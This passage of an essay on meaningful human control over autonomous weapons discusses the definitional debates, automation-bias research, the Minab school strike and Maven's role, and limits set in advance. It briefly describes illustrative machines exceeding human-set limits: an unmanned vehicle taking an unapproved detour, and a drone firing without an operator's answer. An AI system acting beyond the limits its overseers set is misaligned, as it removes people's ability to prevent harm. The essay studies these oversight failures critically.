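The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) disputes the tracking condition in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. He gives the example of an office thermostat that keeps the room at the temperature its owner has set. A colleague with a medical condition may fall ill if the room is too cold, which is a moral reason to raise the temperature. The thermostat cannot respond to that reason, yet its owner plainly controls it. Similarly, a person who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls the rifle, though they use it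 criminally. Wood adds that no international law requires weapons to respond to reasons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that "the system" in their account includes the operators and their screens. A rifle does not have to recognise a civilian if the soldier holding it does. In the thermostat case, the owner and the thermostat together failed to respond to the colleague's illness. Wood also concedes that someone who fires blindly does not control where each bullet lands. He is describing control over a device, while the tracking condition concerns control over what happens to people. UNIDIR's question about the object of control applies here too. Control over the gun does little for a driver approaching the gate unless it includes control over who is shot.

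### Oversight, judgement, command and responsibility

Several nearby words often stand in for control, and each of them can be present without it.

A major who reads the gate gun's log every month and can have the profile changed has oversight. This may prevent future mistakes, but it doesn't give the major control over a shot as it happens.

Judgement is the act of weighing the facts and reaching a conclusion. The guard may see a child in the car and judge it harmless, then find that the stop button is broken. The United States prefers the word "judgement" to "control", and its Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Lieber Institute, the American government argued that a focus on control would obscure the real difficulties, that no single level of judgement suits every context, and that computers might perform some functions better than people.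 The choice of word matters in practice because an officer can exercise judgement at dusk about a car that arrives at midnight, but control requires that somebody's judgement still affects what happens to that car.

Command is the authority to give a task and set its limits. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian military doctrine, which lists the elements of command as responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability. The doctrine defines control more narrowly, as authority over part of what subordinates do in carrying out orders. When the telephone line is down, the base commander still commands the guard but cannot affect a particular shot.

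Responsibility determines who must answer for the result. The commander may be responsible for a shot she could not have stopped if she put an untrained guard in the gatehouse. An army can also assign responsibility by writing an officer's name on a form, which gives the officer no power over the gun. A hacker who takes over the gun has control without any authority to use it. Most of the definitions therefore require accountability in addition to control over the attack.

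### The objection that the term is vague

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) blames the word "meaningful" for much of the failure to agree on rules. He writes that some people take it to mean a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer who coded part of the targeting software years earlier exercises some of the control. Two governments could then both endorse meaningful human control while one deploys the unattended gate gun and the other wants to ban it.

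In a later paper, Article 36 called "meaningful human control" a placeholder, and in 2015 it told diplomats that the term was a way to structure the debate. Having a common phrase helped governments discuss how people should use weapons before they had agreed on what "autonomous" meant. Armies and courts have spent decades applying other inexact terms in the law of war, such as "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions, to real cases, but nobody has yet done the same for meaningful human control.

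Another reply is that the definitions have much in common. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) combines them into a sequence. The user's awareness of the weapon and its surroundings informs the choice of a suitable weapon and settings ("weaponeering") and of where and when to use it ("context control"). Together these let the user predict the result, which makes it fair to hold the user accountable. At the gate, an officer who knew that farmers speed on the road at harvest time could raise the speed threshold or close the road, and would then have a better idea of whom the gun might hit.

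According to the Lieber Institute, the United Nations Secretary-General's 2024 report collected a similar list of elements from governments, including sufficient information, limits on targets, time and area, and the ability to change or stop a mission. Zamani objects that the list mixes legal duties with technical features that do not suit every weapon, since some munitions cannot be recalled after launch.

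People largely agree on the elements of meaningful human control in these lists, but they still disagree, as the table shows, about whether somebody must decide on each attack when it happens or an earlier decision can be enough. A more precise definition would require choosing one of these answers, and some governments would then reject it. The talks have since moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood suggests that some states found the older term too politicised, and he regards the new one as a continuation of the same idea.

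### A ban in disguise?

Wood thinks that some definitions of meaningful human control prohibit autonomous weapons while appearing only to set conditions for their use. If people must control every individual attack directly, no unattended weapon can qualify. He argues that this requirement would also prohibit many missile defences, which most critics of autonomous weapons accept.

The word "disguise" is unfair to the campaigners, who have openly called for a ban, as Wood acknowledges. In 2015 Article 36 said it did not see the phrase as a framework for developing fully autonomous weapons, and it would be very difficult to show meaningful control over them. Wood's point about missile defences is stronger, although it depends on what counts as one attack. Article 36 allows an attack to include several objects, so a crew that switches on a Phalanx against six approaching missiles might be making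 one decision about one attack. It would be much harder to describe everything that drives up to the gate between dusk and dawn as a single attack.

According to Wood, a person can control an unattended weapon through limits set in advance, such as where it operates and what it can fire at. He distinguishes systems that extend the user's will from systems that people offload it onto. For example, a soldier who wants to destroy the tanks in an area might send a weapon that cannot tell tanks from bulldozers. If the soldier knows this and sends it at night, when bulldozers are unlikely to be there, Wood considers the weapon under meaningful human control, even if it hits a bulldozer. The user must be competent enough to foresee what the weapon may do. Wood also assumes that users act in good faith and that the weapon does not keep learning in the field.

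By contrast, an analyst who defers to software that recommends targets offloads a decision onto it. Wood considers this a loss of control, even though a person makes the final choice and the software cannot fire anything. His account can therefore reverse the usual ranking, because the unattended gate gun may be under more meaningful human control than a gun whose guard approves each shot.

An officer who switched the gun on knowing that it would fire on about a hundred harmless speeding drivers a year would still have control in Wood's sense. Wood would condemn the officer for breaking other legal and moral rules, but his version of meaningful human control would not itself protect the drivers.

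The other difficulty is consistency. Wood thinks that a person who fires blindly has control and misuses it, and it isn't obvious why a guard who presses the button without looking should have less. Wood would answer that the machine has supplied the guard's decision. But the machine may be carrying out the decision of the commander who chose the profile and ordered the guard to follow it, so whether this counts as control depends on whose will the system is supposed to extend.

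### Human command and mindful control

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace control with "meaningful human command". They argue that close control of a machine requires a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam, and loses the speed that makes autonomy useful. Armies already use an alternative called mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to proceed. Devitt's earlier proposal of the same name, from 2023, drew on advance directives, in which patients set out what care they would accept.

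In a fictional example from Hepworth and colleagues, a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an unmanned vehicle. The commander chooses one of three routes and orders the vehicle to report any deviation that adds more than 5% to the journey time. When dust makes the vehicle easier to see, it slows down, which adds 2–3%, within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a request for permission, but the message fails, and it takes the detour anyway because the overall order was to save the soldier. The commander approves the detour after it has begun.

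A good human subordinate might have done the same, and yet the machine exceeded a limit because it could not reach the person who had set it. The commander could still have ordered the vehicle back. But if the gate gun lost contact and fired on a car outside its profile to fulfil the general order to protect the base, later approval would not undo the harm to the driver.

Commanders can trust human subordinates because they share training and a culture, and because an army can punish a soldier who abuses that trust. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not apply to machines in the same way, so they rely on testing, training people and machines together, and accountability at the level of the whole unit. They explain who has authority over an autonomous machine, but give less reason to believe that the machine will understand the limits of an order as a person would.

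Holland Michel argues that "meaningful" is too passive, because a user can have a stop button, a chain of command and a checklist without ever thinking about the target. He proposes "mindful" control, in which the user is present, conscious and undistracted, and notices when tiredness, stress or prejudice may be affecting the decision. For instance, a weapon's screen might require the user to check another source for nearby civilians before approving an attack. After a mistaken attack, investigators could ask whether the user was attentive and questioned the software. He notes that Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute has proposed a similar idea, "meaningful human deliberation".

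This standard would exclude the guard who presses whenever the lamp lights, and it would give armies a reason to design screens that make people think. Holland Michel calls it measurable but proposes no measure, and an investigator can examine a log more easily than a state of mind. He also writes that nobody can rush a mindful act. If so, a crew with five seconds to stop a missile would have to think before switching the defence to automatic, which again raises the question of how far in advance people can make a decision.

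Attention cannot make up for missing information either. A guard who concentrates fully on the white car, but sees only its speed and a red frame, still does not know whether it is carrying a bomb or a bleeding passenger.

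## When a person approves but does not control

For pressing the button to count as control, the guard needs information, the time to use it, the competence to judge it, and the authority to refuse without punishment. When one of these is missing, the log still records a human approval, but the software or the people who configured it have in effect decided what happens to the driver.

Suppose the guard has excellent video of the car but only two seconds to watch it. That is long enough to press a button but not to weigh what the video shows, so the guard will follow a habit or standing order that existed before the car appeared.

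If the guard has two minutes but sees only the red frame, and the software is usually right, the sensible choice is to agree with it every time. Independent information is evidence the software did not use to produce the label, such as a call from the base hospital saying that a patient is on the way. A replay of the radar track is not independent, because it repeats any mistake in the track.

Even with plenty of time and a thermal camera, a guard has to know how to tell a rifle from a crutch in infrared. Competence also includes knowing how the system tends to fail. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had little training in recognising false alarms.

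Without the authority to refuse, the guard may correctly judge the driver harmless and press the button anyway, because the last guard who refused lost his post. The threshold rule also applies to punishment. If wrongly holding fire is punished nine times as severely as wrongly firing, a guard who cared only about avoiding punishment would fire whenever the chance of an attack exceeded 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research which found that people usually blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which would favour refusal, but an army can reverse this effect through its orders and promotions. A refusal also has to take effect. At Kenwood High School, the police arrived even though security staff had already cancelled the camera's alarm.

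An investigator can check these conditions without knowing what the guard was thinking. The log records how long the guard had to decide, and the screen's design determines what the guard could see. A test can measure the guard's competence, and personnel records may show what happened to people who refused.

### Automation bias and complacency

Even a guard who meets all four conditions may follow the machine without questioning it. Automation bias produces errors of omission, when a person misses something because the software gave no alert, and errors of commission, when a person acts on a wrong recommendation. Complacency, the habit of checking a system less because it has usually been right, contributes to both. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found more of these errors when automation was constantly highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving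 the gate gun's software could therefore make the guard worse at catching the mistakes that remain.

In one of the best-known experiments, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had eighty students do a simplified flying task while watching a set of gauges (*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, 1999). Half of the students had a computer that alerted them when a gauge needed attention. The gauges were always right, but the computer was occasionally wrong. When it missed an event, the students using it responded only about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for those working without one. When it recommended a wrong action, students took that action in about 65% of cases. They often did not look at the gauges, even though these were in front of them.

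*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested people who had only their own memory to check a robot's advice against. In the first experiment, 135 people acted as drone operators. In each of 12 rounds they saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, the participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it was fallible and that the decision was theirs. They did not know that it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

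When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. If they had reversed at that rate regardless of whether they were right, accuracy would have fallen to about 46%, so they retained some sense of when they had been mistaken. They were also more likely to reverse an "enemy" identification than to switch to one. People who reversed had been less confident in their first answer than those who did not (49 against 66 on a 100-point scale), and they were no more confident afterwards. In a second experiment, with virtual robots that varied in how human they looked, most people again reversed their answers when the robot disagreed at random.

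A person who half remembers a symbol, and has been given no reason to think the robot worthless, may reasonably defer to it, so this deference is not necessarily bias. Holbrook and colleagues did not tell participants how accurate they or the robot had been, and did not intend the task to simulate real targeting. The result is good evidence about people who must approve a lethal decision but cannot check the advice, and weaker evidence about analysts who can open another file to check it.

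The largest test is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI then gave a recommendation, right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards distrusting it. Those who knew a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most knowledge. Overall, people were more likely to change their answer when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

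Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the comparison group. (The paper's text gives rates of 6.5% and 11.6%, while its summary tables give 14% and 23%.) Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in training. Whether the adviser was human or software made almost no difference. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the cadets' trust follows the evidence.

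Skill may explain part of the gap. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is nearly guessing loses little by taking advice. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the advice led the civilians to a wrong answer 9% of the time. That figure appears to include rounds in which the advice was right, so the rate for wrong advice alone would be higher.

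Other work has found little automation bias, or has found too little trust in the machine. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks resembling their own work. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military ethical dilemmas, participants doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none mentioned following it blindly, but people's accounts of their reasons are weaker evidence than their choices. Kahn and colleagues class the Vincennes as a case of too little trust, because the ship's computer had correct data on the airliner and the crew believed otherwise.

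Expertise also gives only partial protection against wrong automated suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with an AI's suggested category, which was sometimes deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were about 80% and 20%. The radiologists were doing a familiar task and could see the scans themselves. No patient depended on their answers, which may have made them less careful than usual.

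The size of the bias therefore varies greatly with the people, the task and their chance to check the label. An army that wants to know how often its reviewers follow a wrong label has to test them on its own system.

### The arithmetic of review

The system that watched a million people raised about 1,010 alarms, ten of them true. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each alarm can review them all in about 5.6 hours, within one shift. At five minutes each, the work takes 84 hours, or more than ten shifts. An Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, although Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong.

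If the officer keeps all ten true alarms, the result depends on how many of the 1,000 false ones the officer rejects.

| False alarms rejected | False alarms passed | Share of approved alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1% |
| 50% | 500 | 2% |
| 90% | 100 | 9% |
| 99% | 10 | 50% |

An officer who rejects 900 of 1,000 false alarms still approves action against 100 harmless people, ten for every threat. That may be a good result if approval leads to a bag search, but the officer's high success rate does not make it acceptable if approval leads to a missile strike.

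Even 90% is optimistic unless the officer has other evidence. A man carrying a long umbrella, photographed from behind, may look like a man with a rifle to both the software and the officer. Harmless cases reach a reviewer only if they resemble threats closely enough to pass the threshold, so they are harder to judge than the average harmless case.

An approval rate can show that a reviewer is not really checking alarms or names, but it cannot prove that the reviewer is. An officer who approved 95% of these 1,010 alarms must have approved at least 949 false ones. On a target list that is 90% correct, a perfect reviewer would approve 90% of the names, but so would someone who rejected every tenth name without looking. Telling these two reviewers apart requires knowing which names were wrong.

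### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, by Airwars, a group that documents civilian deaths, gives the fullest count of the victims. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total at between 157 and 168. The list of names addresses much of the objection an Iranian-American journalist had raised to Fox News in March, that only the Iranian government had confirmed any figures.

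The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* cites satellite images showing that, between 2013 and 2016, the building was fenced off, three public entrances were opened and a sports field was marked out. The walls were blue and pink, and the school had been online for years. Experts matched missile fragments to the Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to use in this war.

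The cause is less certain, because nearly everything published about it comes from unnamed officials, and much of it from Bloomberg alone. By their account, the Defense Intelligence Agency's record still listed the building as part of the base. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and written a note, but *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, published by The Decoder, reports that the note was in a tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the record.

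In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation described the final days before the strike. The administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Staff entered the Minab site and other potential targets into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines more than 150 data sources and helps staff plan attacks. The system's output included the site among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists took hours in earlier wars, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes.

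According to the same officials, some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain where that expectation came from. Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the civilian harm reduction teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No one from those teams reviewed the site.

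In an earlier article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who blamed the analysts who had built the target list over decades. They said that the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, and that a fixed base would already have been on the list. Albergotti adds that AI could have prevented the strike, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple web search would have revealed the school. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model that the military used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas Albergotti describes Claude's work as scanning and summarising documents.

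These accounts agree that people created the record and that it was out of date. They differ on whether reliance on software helped it go uncorrected until the launch. The September sources were directly involved in the investigation, which gives their version more weight, but nobody outside the government can check it. No published evidence shows that an AI model itself classified the school as military. The claims that Maven made an old error seem more authoritative and that slower work would have caught it are both inferences.

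The Pentagon had apparently not published its main report on the Iran school strike by early December. In early March, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that military investigators thought American forces were likely responsible. Hegseth then announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that a related intelligence review had been delayed. By October, the main report had been nearly complete for months, and officials planned to withhold it until at least after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.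 Both houses of Congress had draft provisions to force its release.

Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that on 17 September a United Nations fact-finding mission said it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had struck the school and a sports facility, and that both strikes were war crimes. The mission said that the American failure to verify the school as a target "went beyond negligence". Before the September disclosures, Just Security had argued that an attack based on an outdated record that nobody in the chain knew was wrong would breach the duty to verify but would not show the intent required by the International Criminal Court's statute. Just Security thought a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law was more realistic.

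### Human error or system error

The record on the school was probably correct at first, but it became wrong as the building changed. One analyst noticed, but the note went no further because nobody had connected two databases. Later staff trusted the database, and some trusted Maven to check it, but Palantir did not regard that check as its job. Lawyers also reviewed targets, but Just Security points out that a legal review based on the same record would not have revealed the mistake.

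"Human error" fits this account in that the software reportedly did not misread any image. It fits less well if it means that a particular person did the job badly, because most of those involved may have done their usual part while relying on a check that no one was making. "System error" describes the missing check better, but people built the system, cut its staff and set its pace. An inquiry's choice of label would tend to shape its remedy, with "human error" leading to discipline and "system error" to new software.

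Outdated records can lead to deadly strikes even without an AI system like Maven. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. But faster planning can multiply the harm by producing longer target lists. If one record in 500 is out of date in a way that matters, a list of 100 targets will contain 0.2 such errors on average, and a list of 1,000 will contain two.

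Independent information was the condition for real review most clearly missing at Minab. Several people looked at the target, but apparently all of them relied on the same record. Time was short, but only 63 people, each working two eight-hour shifts, could have spent an hour on each of 1,000 targets. But armies adopt such software partly so that they need fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps using Maven did with 20 staff what had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Twenty people would each need to work 50 hours to give every target an hour.

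The people involved may also have lacked competence. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, called targeting a moribund career field and said he had struggled to fill targeting jobs as early as 2017. Nothing published suggests that anyone doubted the target and was afraid to say so.

It is also unclear whether anyone reconsidered after the first impact. The Los Angeles Times reports two missiles and Just Security three. According to Just Security, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first, and the second hit that room. A photograph caption published by Fox News puts the strikes about 40 minutes apart, which would have left time to look at the target again, but a munitions expert told Reuters that they were probably simultaneous or nearly so.

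### Remedies for reviewers

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that found that the most effective designs make people engage with a recommendation and verify it independently. One such design shows the evidence first and withholds the recommendation until the reviewer has answered. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar designs on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People using these designs followed wrong AI advice less often than people who simply saw the advice with an explanation, but they still followed it sometimes, and they disliked the designs that worked best.

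Having the reviewer answer before the system does is not enough. The people in Holbrook's experiment had answered before the robot spoke, and most changed their answers when it disagreed. The evidence also has to stay on the screen so that the reviewer can go back to it. Long use of a system may also weaken independent judgement. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it.

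A second reviewer is a stronger safeguard when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each of two officers passes 10% of the 1,000 false alarms, ten get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 100 do when they make the same mistakes. Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) found that two-person crews in a simulated cockpit were as likely as individuals to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. The second officer should therefore work from a different source and not see the first officer's answer. A civilian-harm specialist with a current map of Minab might have provided such a check, although it is unclear whether it would have raised doubts about the site.

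Supervisors can also hide test cases with known answers among the real ones. Airport X-ray software does this by inserting pictures of weapons into images of real bags. The practice is meant to counter people's tendency to miss things that rarely appear, such as the mistakes on a mostly correct target list. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

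Supervisors can also use planted cases to measure how well a reviewer catches errors. If an officer catches 45 of 50 planted errors, the observed detection rate is 90%, and the true rate is probably between about 78% and 97%. This works only for the kinds of error that supervisors think to plant. A test made up of blurred photographs would not have shown whether anyone would notice a ten-year-old record. With live weapons, the system must stop an approved test case before anyone acts on it.

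Caps on the number of cases have the least direct evidence, and the argument for them is mostly arithmetic. An officer who must spend five minutes on each case can handle 96 in an eight-hour shift, so a commander with more cases than that needs more officers or fewer attacks. A cap gives officers time to review each case but does not ensure that they use it, and more time to review the old record would not have saved the school.

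Some evidence supports training reviewers and holding them accountable. Skitka's crew study found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. In a related experiment the same year, people made fewer errors of both kinds when they knew they would have to answer for their accuracy. Accountability for accuracy differs from punishing refusals because it holds reviewers equally responsible for wrong approvals and wrong rejections.

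Since the strike, according to a person familiar with the work, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has already caught some. This check might have found the school. But it might also give reviewers another reason to assume that someone else has looked, so its value depends on whether they still check the target themselves when it flags nothing.

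## Control through limits set in advance

People can control a system without reviewing each case by setting limits beforehand on where and when it may act, against what, and with how much force. The officer who switches on the gate gun at dusk and goes inside relies on such limits, whether or not anyone chose them carefully.

In a position paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) treats each target that such a weapon engages as a separate attack. It considers each attack to begin when a person switches the weapon on, because people can make the legal assessments only before then. The officer therefore has to judge at dusk whether every shot the gun might fire before dawn would be lawful, whoever drives up. The ICRC argues that such a legal judgment is possible only if strict limits reduce the number of things that could happen.

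In May 2021, the ICRC first proposed limits on the types of target autonomous weapons may attack, the duration, area and scale of their use, and the situations in which armies may use them. It would also require supervision by someone who can step in, and would ban weapons that target people and weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Armies already observe many of these limits. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), they generally use autonomous weapons other than mines only against military objects such as missiles and warships, mostly away from civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene.

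### Setting the limits at the gate

The army could allow the gun to fire only at vehicles on the last 100 metres of road, so that a tractor in the next field is never a target. When setting this limit, the army also has to consider where the bullets go. A machine-gun bullet can fly for kilometres, so a gun that aims only at the road may still hit a house behind it.

A time limit reduces the number of harmless drivers who come near the gun. On the earlier figures (100,000 cars a year, with one harmless driver in a thousand speeding), about 11 cars pass in an hour if traffic is steady. The chance that the gun fires on a harmless driver is about 1% in that hour and about 13% over a twelve-hour night. An officer who switches the gun on for one hour after a warning of an attack endangers few drivers, and a car that speeds during that hour is more likely to be hostile.

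The ICRC's limit on target types would change the gate most. It would allow autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus carrying troops is a military objective only through its use, and that use may have ended by the time the weapon strikes. A family car full of explosives is also at most a military objective by use, so the gun could not fire on it without a person's decision, however fast it approached. The army would lose the automatic defence against car bombs that it bought the gun to provide. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked governments to restore this limit after it disappeared from their draft.

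A cap on engagements might allow one burst and then lock the gun until an officer resets it. This would not protect the first driver, but it would limit the harm from a repeated error. If somebody knocks the radar and it reads every speed 30 kilometres an hour too high, a gun without a cap will fire on car after car. The ICRC points to a precedent in the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which permits certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition engages a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself.

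A warning must give people enough time to obey it. A car at 80 kilometres an hour covers 30 metres in 1.35 seconds, and a driver may need about 1.5 seconds to reach the brake. If the floodlight comes on at 130 metres and the gun fires at 100, the gun will shoot even a driver who reacted as fast as possible. If the light comes on at 150 metres, a driver who braked hard on a dry road would still be travelling at just under 60 kilometres an hour at the 100-metre line, and faster in rain or on worn tyres. IHL requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. In the ICRC's view, an army cannot use its choice of an autonomous weapon to excuse a missing warning if another weapon would have allowed one.

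### Safe defaults and stop functions

Someone also has to choose what the gun does when a sensor fails, the link to the gatehouse drops, or the software cannot classify a car. At the gate, the gun could hold its fire while a steel barrier rises and an alarm sounds. The same default would be unsafe on a ship under missile attack, where holding fire may kill the crew.

A stop button's command cannot reach the gun if the link is jammed or broken. Engineers can instead have the gatehouse send a permission signal every second and make the gun lock as soon as the signals stop. An attacker with a jammer could then disarm the gun, which is another reason to have the barrier. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines applied the same principle, requiring unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. The ICRC would similarly require autonomous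 weapons that nobody can supervise to have an effective way of destroying or neutralising themselves.

Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* reports a talk in which Anja Dahlmann called the arrangement with the least human control "boxed autonomy". People set all the safeguards beforehand, and the machine follows predefined failure modes when it detects a problem. This does not protect people from a problem the machine does not detect, such as the misaligned launcher in the Flight 752 shootdown.

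### Referring doubtful cases to a person

Software can also leave a case unclassified. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace research on this idea to 1970. In the simplest design, a system has two thresholds instead of one. It dismisses cases below the lower threshold, responds automatically to cases above the upper one, and refers everything between them to a person.

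The threshold rule can be extended to find the two values. As before, *p* is the probability that the car is hostile, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. Let C_R be the cost of referring a case, including the delay, the guard's time and the guard's own mistakes. Referral is the cheapest choice when C_R is lower than both the expected cost of holding fire, *p* × C_M, and the expected cost of firing, (1 − *p*) × C_F. Solving for *p* gives

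C_R / C_M < *p* < 1 − C_R / C_F

If the penalty is 100 for a false alarm, 200 for a miss and 10 for a referral, the gun should refer every car with a probability of being hostile between 5% and 90% to a person. If a shortage of time raises the referral penalty to 40, that range shrinks to between 20% and 60%. At a referral penalty of about 67, the range disappears, and the gun would fire on any car more likely than about one in three to be hostile, without referring any to a person.

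That policy minimizes total loss under the assumed values, but it may well be unlawful. An army could instead fix the upper threshold at 90% and accept more misses when time is short. It could also remove the upper threshold, so that the software may dismiss a car by itself but only a person can order fire.

Referring a car to a guard takes time that may not be available at the gate. A car at 54 kilometres an hour travels 120 metres in the eight seconds a guard spends looking and deciding. Ten cars referred in the same minute would need 80 seconds of the guard's attention. Referral therefore works best when something harmless, such as a barrier, can hold the car in the meantime.

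*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes two ways to choose the size of the band. Developers can fix the share of cases that the software must handle alone and then minimise its errors on them. They can also fix the error rate and let the software handle as many cases as that rate allows. The first method doesn't guarantee that the automatic decisions are accurate enough to control a gun, but an army with one guard will be tempted to use it because it guarantees that the guard can handle the remaining cases.

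Under either method, the guard never reviews the system's confident errors. If the gun fires on 20 cars that each score 95%, and the scores are accurate, one of those cars is probably harmless. The driver who mistook the floodlight for an ambush might well score above 95%.

Researchers call it "ambiguity rejection" when software abstains on a case that falls between two thresholds, and "novelty rejection" when it abstains on a case very different from its training data. Novelty rejection might catch a snowplough if the developers never showed the software one. It would not catch the frightened driver, because the developers trained the software to find fast cars that ignore lights. Only information from outside the sensors, such as a call from the driver, could reveal that error.

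### Judgement across the life of a system

In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco imagines a drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that they will enter a residential area in 15 seconds. The drone sends a request for permission to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left, the drone fires without an answer and kills six noncombatants.

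Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control. In her example, developers had set the limits of the drone's behaviour, and a campaign planner had authorised it to strike in remote areas. Arguably the most important decision was to make the drone treat silence as permission. With the opposite default, the operator's hesitation would have prevented the strike.

On this view, people can build judgement into a system at every stage. Designers decide whether the screen at the gate reads "95% hostile" or "5% harmless", which may affect what the guard does. Testers choose which drivers, vehicles and weather to include. A senior official decides which bases may have the gun, and the base commander sets its hours and its arc of fire. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that a commander's limits can matter more than a last-minute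 intervention. Operators get tired and overloaded and tend to trust the machine too much, and in some ways they have the least control of anyone involved.

When the judgement is divided among many people, each can assume that someone else has made it, as some staff reportedly did with Maven before the Minab strike. Just Security therefore recommends that governments specify who makes each judgement, and when. Trabucco does not claim that the stages together amount to meaningful human control.

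Governments discussed the same question in May 2025. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the United Nations expert group, had circulated a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Varella (2025), in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, he asked whether people must always have direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before that point. He also asked which features of the situation should determine how much control is needed, and when.

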